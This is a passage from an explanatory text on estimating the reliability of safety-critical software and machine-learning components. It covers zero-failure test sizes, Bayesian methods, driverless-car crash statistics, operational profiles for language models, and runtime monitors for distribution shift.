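The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 0.0001 takes 29,956 demands without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number rises to about 46,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both numbers. By the same rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that Pai's component misses at most 1 No Entry sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 signs without a miss, or 7,500 flights at two signs per flight.

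The 95 per cent means that a detector exactly at the limit would pass only one such test in 20. It is not the probability that a detector which has passed is below the limit. That probability also depends on how likely the detector was to be below the limit before the test.

Components that meet the requirement can also fail the test. A detector with half the permitted failure probability would pass only 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of that probability would pass 74 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a component more than ten times better than the requirement or a longer test that allows some failures.

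Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to infer a reliability level from the hours in their operating logs without checking that the mathematics applies. The demands in the log must have the same distribution as those in future use, which is particularly hard to ensure for learned components. Someone must also notice every failure. If a judge catches only 80 per cent of them, a record with no observed failures puts an upper bound on 0.8*p* instead of *p*, and the engineer needs about 37,400 demands to support the same claim.

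The protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, shows how these conditions affect a real decision. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), the software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The developers had tested it intensively, but their tests were not a statistical sample of operational demands. Experts who considered all the evidence agreed that it supported only a rate of 1 in 1,000. After a review of the whole plant, that rate turned out to be enough. Once the reactor had its licence, engineers ran a statistical test large enough to assess the 1 in 10,000 requirement.

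### When a test produces failures

One failure does not rule out a claim, but it increases the number of demands needed to support it. The engineer adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4.74}{p}$$

Further failures add further terms.

| Failures in the test | Demands needed | For *p* below 0.0001 |
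|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*p* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/*p* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/*p* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/*p* | 105,100 |

The engineer has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose a team plans for 30,000 demands, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400. A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

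The table also assumes that nobody changes the component, but most developers who see a failure want to fix it. Littlewood argues that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the demands since the last fix, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The argument is stronger for a neural network, because retraining it on a few missed pedestrians can change its output for any image.

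*Reliability growth models* are a less demanding alternative. They fit a curve to the times between successive failures as developers remove faults, then extrapolate to the current version. In Littlewood's example of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. Total running time had increased nearly 12-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. The models assume that the latest fix worked.

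### Clustered test cases

Test cases often come in groups, such as 20 images from one video or 20 prompts written from one template. Like consecutive images of a taxiway sign, cases in one group tend to fail together, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. Let *m* be the size of each group and *ρ* the correlation between results in the same group, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. The *effective sample size* is then

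$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{2{,}000}{1+19\times 0.1} \approx 690$$

for 2,000 cases in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1. If none of the 2,000 fails, the upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 0.43 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent. With a correlation of 1, the 2,000 cases would be worth only 100, one for each group.

This formula corrects the uncertainty of an average, and it is only a rough guide when a test produces no failures. Such a test also provides no data on how failures cluster, so the analyst has to take the correlation from earlier versions or assume a value.

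Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous test failed. They include the assessor's prior confidence that failures make further failures more likely, or less likely. For example, if the overall failure probability is 0.0001 and each failure is followed by another nine times in ten, failures come in runs of ten on average, separated by long gaps. A test with no failures would then have to last about 300,000 demands to be as surprising as one of 30,000 demands when failures are independent.

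### One failure in a billion missions

In 1993, two NASA researchers applied this reasoning to the reliability that regulators expect of aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

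| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that complex fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies. Their table also understates the testing needed, since it gives only the average wait for one failure. To claim the target with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need to test for three times as many hours without a failure, which would take about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

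Their target is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing through testing that a system meets even the FAA's limit would take about 34 years with 10,000 copies.

Reliability growth models do not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted one such model to six experimental programs and estimated how many bugs a developer would have to remove to reach the target failure rate, assuming each program processed ten inputs a second. One program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

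Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure drops to 1.32 years. Many learned components suit this approach better than flight controls do, because a computer can process stored scans or prompts much faster than they arrive in practice. However, as Butler and Finelli point out, somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it. For rare failures, developers can also choose tests that make failure more likely, then correct the estimated failure rate for that choice.

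### What prior evidence can add

Engineers rarely know nothing about a component before they test it. They may have records of earlier versions, results from its parts or a good understanding of its weaknesses. *Bayesian inference* combines such knowledge with test results. The engineer starts with a *prior distribution*, which states how plausible each value of *p* is before the test, then multiplies it by the probability of the test result for each value. After *n* demands without failure:

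$$\text{posterior}(p) \propto \text{prior}(p)\times(1-p)^n$$

The *posterior distribution* shows how plausible each value of *p* is after the test. It supports statements such as "there is a 95 per cent probability that *p* is below 0.0001", which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence bound.

With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. Take two engineers who both claim to have no strong opinion. One considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The other considers every factor of ten equally likely, from 1 in 10 million up to 1 in 10. Their probabilities that *p* is below 0.0001 would be:

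| Demands without failure | Equal weight to every value | Equal weight to every factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 99.8% |

After 3,000 demands, one engineer would probably reject the detector and the other might accept it, although both have seen the same test results. At 30,000 demands they nearly agree about this claim, but their probabilities for the stricter claim that *p* is below one in a million would be 3 and 43 per cent. If the detector had instead failed 100 times in a million demands, both would estimate *p* at very close to 0.0001, because 100 failures outweigh either prior.

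Littlewood cites a Bayesian rule of thumb, based on a prior with little information, that a system which has run for a given time without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running that long again. An operator who wants to be confident of a year without failure therefore needs a test much longer than a year.

### Using only beliefs an assessor can defend

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that filling in the missing details for convenience can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning" when failures are few. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only part of a prior, typically one statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 in 100,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable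 conclusion.

Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence that *p* is at most *ε*, and let *b* be the limit to demonstrate, with *ε* below *b*. The least favourable prior puts probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst value that the belief allows. It puts the rest just above *b*, where a bad component is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* demands without failure, the probability that the component meets the limit is at least

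$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For a limit of 0.0001 and a belief about 0.00001, reaching 95 per cent takes this many demands:

| Prior confidence that *p* is at most 0.00001 | Demands without failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor with a prior confidence of 90 per cent needs less than a third of the 29,956 demands in the ordinary test, while one with 50 per cent needs slightly more than 29,956. At 95 per cent, the prior belief already meets the requirement, so the whole claim rests on it. A reviewer should therefore examine the reasons for the belief as closely as the test results.

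*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the method's use for self-driving cars and concludes that it could reduce the test mileage to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high. That confidence may be harder to justify for a learned component than for conventional software. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the evidence assessors have used includes experience with similar earlier systems and belief that the system has no faults at all. That belief is hardly credible for a neural network, which Kläs and colleagues expect to retain some faults.

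The belief also has to be at least as strong as the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. On its own, this belief could not support a limit of 1 in 10,000, however long the test, because the least favourable prior would put all the probability just above that limit.

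Failures during the test create another difficulty. The least favourable prior could assign all of the assessor's confidence to a failure probability of zero, and a single failure would then reduce that confidence to nothing, because a component with that probability cannot fail. To prevent this, the assessor also has to state a lower bound, a value above zero that the failure probability is certain not to fall below.

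### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars provide the best public record of how a system with learned components performs in use. In 2016, before any large fleet existed, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving would be needed to demonstrate the cars' safety. They used American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles as benchmarks.

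| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the 3/*p* rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The test in the last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, and the same fleet would need about 500 years to demonstrate an improvement in the death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and suggested pilot studies as an intermediate step.

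By June 2026, Waymo's self-driving cars had travelled further without a human driver than any of the distances for injuries, but not quite as far as the shortest distance for deaths. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, analysed 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with a deployed airbag and with a suspected serious injury than the human benchmark. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

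Waymo now publishes crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco area. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reported them in September 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
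| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The figure for injury crashes is based on about 180 crashes, compared with roughly 1,020 expected from the benchmark. The 95 per cent figure for serious crashes is based on only about three, compared with 58 expected. If the benchmark is exact, the data are consistent with a reduction in serious crashes of about 85 to 99 per cent. The count of serious crashes could rise slightly, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it cannot get the police report in time.

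### Fatal crashes

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, an empty Waymo was among the cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco when an SUV hit them at high speed, killing one person. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes it as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but NBC Bay Area notes that it had a safety driver.

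In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. According to Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove away. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

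The Dallas crash happened after the 271 million miles were recorded, so that record includes two of these crashes. Both would count as "serious injury or death", so they are probably two of the three crashes used to calculate the 95 per cent figure.

Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271 million miles give a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 2.3. Because that bound is above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09, the data do not show that Waymo's rate is lower than the benchmark. Showing this would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 580 million miles with two fatal crashes.

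The benchmark of 1.09 is also a poor match, because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes and includes motorways and vehicles of every kind. Data from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, allow a closer comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, count 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, leaving out motorways, in four areas where Waymo operates. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have six fatal crashes over its mileage, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6 per cent. This is weak evidence that Waymo's fatality rate is lower, and it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. The areas and years compared also differ somewhat. Waymo does not report fatalities separately, because it considers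 its mileage too low for a significant result.

Other vehicles initiated all three crashes, but excluding these crashes would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include blameless drivers, such as those hit while waiting at a red light.

### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers without relying on Waymo's choice of crashes. They started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or involved no actual crash, which left 736.

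Most of these were minor, because companies had to report almost any contact. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. To make the crash counts comparable, the three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22 per cent. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos, over 50 million miles.

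That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a difference of 68 per cent. With the confidence interval, Waymo's rate was between 25 and 40 per cent of the human rate. Counting the same crashes differently changes the result dramatically:

| Driverless Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
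| All in the final sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% fewer |

The top row is not a fair comparison because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that police recorded. The other two rows show how much the result depends on the researchers' judgement. Combining "yes" with "maybe" was the cautious choice. The researchers also checked their answers against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68 per cent of the "yes" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 16 per cent of the rest.

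The result varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, it had 4 per cent more according to the IIHS summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), or 3 per cent more according to the paper.

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in just over half a million miles. Waymo's true rate there could have been from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The San Francisco figure comes from 25 crashes. If the human rate is exact, the true reduction there was probably between 4 and 58 per cent, so Waymo probably had a lower rate than human drivers for crashes of all severities, but the difference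 could be small.

### Benchmarks and what counts as a crash

Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and the figures of Teoh and colleagues give 76 per cent fewer. Their human benchmarks differ much more, at 6.71 and 1.27 crashes per million miles respectively. Waymo multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5 to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and do not correct for unreported crashes, because they have already removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. Both approaches are reasonable, but combining Waymo's benchmark with the crash count from Teoh and colleagues would exaggerate the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

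Comparisons can also mislead when crash rates use different units. An average American crash involves nearly two vehicles, so there are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo's crash rate look about 1.7 times as high, relative to the average, as it really is.

The benchmark describes average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, in cars of every age. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models, a stricter benchmark. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference, but the study does not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers.

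Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and that 81 per cent of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with passengers. Empty cars affect the airbag figures less, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

A crash can also fall outside the definition. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that entered a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. This crash would not count in Waymo's comparison because nothing touched the Waymo. The comparison includes only crashes in which Waymo's vehicle hit something or was hit, because police data on human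 drivers have the same limitation.

The same review covered 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the Waymo. Crash rates describe the whole system in traffic, including other drivers' mistakes. They are the right measure of whether a robotaxi service makes roads safer, but they do not give the probability that its pedestrian detector will fail. To estimate that, an analyst would need to know how many pedestrians the cars encountered and how often the detector missed one without causing harm.

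### Missing mileage and new software

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their vehicles drive. Teoh and colleagues judged that police would probably have learned of 50 crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates without the mileage. Understanding AI adds that Tesla redacts the descriptions in its crash reports, and that Apollo Go claims 118 million driverless miles in China, which publishes no crash data. The evidence for low crash rates comes only from Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, and companies with good records have more reason to publish them. Teoh and colleagues caution against applying their results to other companies.

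Some of the software behind Waymo's record is no longer in use. Waymo combines the miles from every version, arguing that smaller groups would give less certain results and that recent versions account for most of the miles. Combining them is sensible for judging how the service has performed so far, but the result is weaker evidence about the next version. Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment before each release.

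Littlewood's strict rule of restarting the count after every change would make that record almost useless for fatalities. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's total rose from 220 million miles to 271 million, or about 17 million a month. If each version lasted a month and had no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be nearly 18 per 100 million miles, about 16 times Kalra and Paddock's human rate. A month is more informative for injury crashes, because Waymo would expect about 11. A doubling would probably attract attention, though it could take another month to confirm.

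*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes conservative Bayesian methods that carry over evidence from before a change to the system, provided the assessor can defend an assumption that the change was an improvement. It also describes staged deployment, in which a new version starts with limited exposure and the operator extends its use as evidence accumulates.

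That assumption needs support from other tests, because a system with a low crash rate can still have a serious weakness. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Construction sites account for a small part of all driving, so a fault that appears only there would barely affect the average crash rate over 271 million miles.

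## Checking whether test results apply in use

A failure probability estimated from tests applies only to the mix of inputs in the test, the version tested and the failure criterion. It can be wrong for real use even if the team counted failures carefully and calculated the upper confidence bound correctly. If a car's tests include no construction sites, even a million successes provide no evidence of how it will behave at one.

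### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing. In *debug testing*, engineers try to make the system fail to find and fix its faults, so they favour difficult, varied or suspicious inputs. In *acceptance testing*, they choose inputs as they would arise in use and check whether the system fails rarely enough. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres a learner gets wrong, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

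Suppose a team picks 1,000 difficult scenes to test a pedestrian detector, and it fails on 200 of them. If such scenes make up 1 per cent of real encounters, and the detector fails on 0.1 per cent of the others, its failure probability in use is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.3 per cent, not 20 per cent. To calculate this, the team needs to know how common difficult scenes are, which debug testing does not measure.

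Some of the faults in Adams's IBM study each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years on any one machine. A team that removed 100 of them could report great progress, yet each copy of the software would be barely more reliable. Across 10,000 machines, however, a single such fault would cause about two failures a year, so an operator of that many machines might still want to fix it if the failures were severe.

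Zhao considers public benchmarks for language models closer to debug testing when they consist of selected, often difficult tasks. Such benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but a score of 90 per cent does not mean a particular group of users will see one failure in ten.

### How the mix of tasks changes the failure rate

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, show how strongly a failure rate can depend on the operational profile. Their method, HIP-LLM, estimates a failure rate for each type of task and weights it by how often users request that task. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two types of reading task. It answered 90.9 per cent of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55.2 per cent of multiple-choice questions from school reading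 tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. The scores imply these failure rates for different mixes:

| Yes-or-no questions : school reading questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 80:20 | 16.2% | 11.2% |
| 48:52 | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 20:80 | 37.7% | 14.8% |
| 10:90 | 41.2% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's failure rate more than doubles between the 80:20 and 20:80 mixes. The difference grows over longer runs of tasks. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o has a 17 per cent chance of completing ten in a row with the 80:20 mix, but less than 1 per cent with the 20:80 mix. Independence is plausible if each task starts in a new conversation, as it did in these tests. The mix affects Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less because its two scores are similar.

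The 48:52 mix reflects only the number of questions in the two test sets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used it to represent real use but warn against doing so for an actual deployment. The score of 55.2 per cent also deserves checking, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82 per cent on the same questions. How the researchers posed or marked the questions may explain part of the gap.

### Estimating the operational profile

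An operator can estimate from its records how common the main types of task are, without judging whether each answer was correct. The frequency of rare tasks is harder to estimate, because a month of records may contain none. Privacy rules may also prevent the operator from reading conversations, and the users who send feedback may not be typical. Zhao suggests collecting extra data on rare but serious demands, and combining data from small groups of users with data from similar groups.

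If the records contain too little data for an exact profile, Zhao recommends using a range of plausible ones. Suppose an operator believes that between 10 and 40 per cent of GPT-4o's tasks will resemble the school reading questions. The failure rate would then be between 12.7 and 23.4 per cent. If the limit is 25 per cent, the model meets it across the whole range, so the operator does not need a better estimate. If the limit is 20 per cent, the model meets it only while these harder tasks make up less than about 30 per cent of the total, so the operator should check whether their share is below that.

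With many types of task, the analyst looks for the worst profile that the ranges allow, which gives as much weight as possible to the tasks with the highest failure rates. HIP-LLM can also represent uncertain task shares as probability distributions. In its published results, however, the ranges describe the assessor's prior beliefs about the failure rates, and each calculation uses fixed task shares. A wide band around the result therefore doesn't necessarily cover uncertainty about how the system will be used.

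The profile also needs testing. Zhao proposes checking whether it helps predict failures in later operation. If an estimate based on January's profile is well below the failure rate in February, the operator should find out whether the mix of tasks changed or the estimated failure rates for particular tasks were wrong.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Broad task types can conceal large differences between individual inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the inputs much more finely. Their method is for models that sort inputs into classes, and it has four steps:

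1. Divide the input space into small cells, so that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, the analyst measures the smallest distance between two known examples with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate the probability *w*ᵢ that the next input falls into cell *i*. The method spreads each collected example over its neighbourhood and adds up the results, which gives a smooth map of where inputs are common.
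3. Estimate the share *λ*ᵢ of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong, by sampling points from the cell. The correct label comes from any known example in the cell. If there is none, the method uses the label that the model itself gives most often there. If a cell contains examples with different labels, the method cautiously counts every input in it as a failure.
4. Multiply and add:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_i w_i\,\lambda_i$$

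Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem set by the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, where each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. The closest examples with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells. They then tried two more artificial datasets of the same form:

| Dataset | Error on test examples | Average over cells, equally weighted | Average over cells, weighted by use |
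|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens problem, weighting by use raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.49 per cent because the model makes most of its mistakes where inputs are common. But the cell method gives a much lower failure probability than the ordinary test, even though the ordinary test estimates the same probability directly if the examples represent real use, as the cell method assumes. The gap is largest for the sparse data, where more cells have no known example and the model's own output is used as the "correct" label. If the model makes the same mistake throughout such a cell, the method counts every output there as correct, which probably explains part of the gap.

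The published upper bound for the Siemens problem, 0.4899 per cent, also looks too low. The formula gives that figure only if the number printed as the variance is really the standard deviation. If the number is the variance, the bound should be about 0.9 per cent.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training the underwater vehicle's detector on deliberately altered images reduced the estimated failure probability. The same kind of training reduced the average precision of the robot's detector from 0.98 to about 0.81 and may have made it less reliable overall, because resistance to small disturbances is of little use if the detector gets the undisturbed image wrong.

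The method is hard to apply when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. Each of the underwater vehicle's images contains 196,608 numbers. Dong and colleagues used a neural network to compress them to eight, but dividing each of those into 250 parts would still give about 15 billion billion cells. They therefore examined only small regions around a random sample of the collected images, so no region represents a lighting condition that never appears in those images. They also treated the errors in estimating *w*ᵢ and *λ*ᵢ as negligible compared with the sampling error, which is hard to justify when the data are sparse.

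### Estimating performance by situation

A coarser division can be more practical. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide driving into situations such as "foggy at dawn or dusk" and record successes and failures separately for each. They assume that the failure probability is roughly constant within a situation. They tested a recent object detector on the validation images of a large public driving dataset and counted how many of the labelled people it detected.

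| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

These rates are per marked person, probably including many who were too far away to be in danger, so they are not hazard rates. The foggy estimate is slightly above the raw share of 5 in 22 because the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every situation. If the 22 people were independent cases, the true share would be between about 8 and 45 per cent, clearly worse than in daylight. But several of them may have been in the same image, which would weaken the evidence.

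Such a weakness is hard to see in an overall rate. If the detector had missed all 22 people in the fog, the share of people it found across all situations would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points.

CUBICS also combines the situations into one estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, the estimate is 65.3 per cent, the same as with simple pooling, but the uncertainty is about 21 times as large on the method's scale. The 24,650 observations therefore leave about as much uncertainty as 1,150 would in a simple count. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with few data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

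The method has to assign each result to the situation the car was in. If a weather sensor gives an 80 per cent probability of fog and 20 per cent of clear weather, CUBICS adds 0.8 of an observed failure to the foggy record and 0.2 to the clear one. Wrong assignments can hide a weakness. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy record, the estimated performance in fog improved noticeably, because that record contained so few real foggy cases.

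### Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it meets in use. A road operator might introduce a new sign, a hospital might buy a different scanner, or winter might arrive after a summer of testing. SafeML is a set of statistical measures for detecting such changes while a system is running. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the procedure:

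1. During training, engineers store the distribution of each feature of the data, separately for each class.
2. In use, the monitor collects a batch of inputs and calculates the same distributions, using the classes that the model assigns.
3. It measures the distance between the stored and new distributions, then uses repeated resampling to test whether chance could explain the difference.
4. If the distance is below a threshold set by the user, the system relies on the model's decisions.

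In earlier experiments, this distance correlated with a classifier's performance, according to *StaDRe and StaDRo* (2022). Whether a threshold on the distance is safe depends on how strongly the two correlate in the application.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a causal safety model. In the paper's simulation, automated vehicles follow a human-driven lead vehicle, and a neural network reads the traffic signs. SafeML compares the red, green and blue values of each image with those of the training images. It flags the image if chance alone would produce the difference in any colour at most 1 per cent of the time. A Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and sensor quality, then assigns one of six states. The most serious, "critical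 ML failure", switches the vehicle to a simpler fallback mode.

With that threshold, the monitor should flag between 1 and 3 per cent of ordinary images. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every three to ten seconds on average. A practical system would have to use longer batches or require repeated flags before changing how the vehicle drives.

To estimate the probability of failure from a monitor that flags unusual inputs, the analyst has to measure how often the model fails on both flagged and unflagged inputs. The model may read an unusual image correctly or misread a familiar one. Suppose it fails on 30 per cent of flagged inputs and 1 per cent of the others. If the monitor flags 5 per cent of inputs, the overall failure rate is 2.45 per cent. If the share of flagged inputs rises to 20 per cent, the estimate rises to 6.8 per cent. The new estimate assumes that newly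 flagged inputs are as difficult as earlier ones, which may be wrong if the shift has a new cause.

### The model's confidence as an estimate

Many models attach a confidence to each output, such as "pedestrian, 95 per cent". A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with 80 per cent confidence, for example, are correct about 80 per cent of the time (*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, 2026). If a model were calibrated in use, an analyst could estimate its failure rate without labelled data from use by subtracting each confidence from 100 per cent and averaging the results.

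Here is an invented test of 1,000 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0 points |

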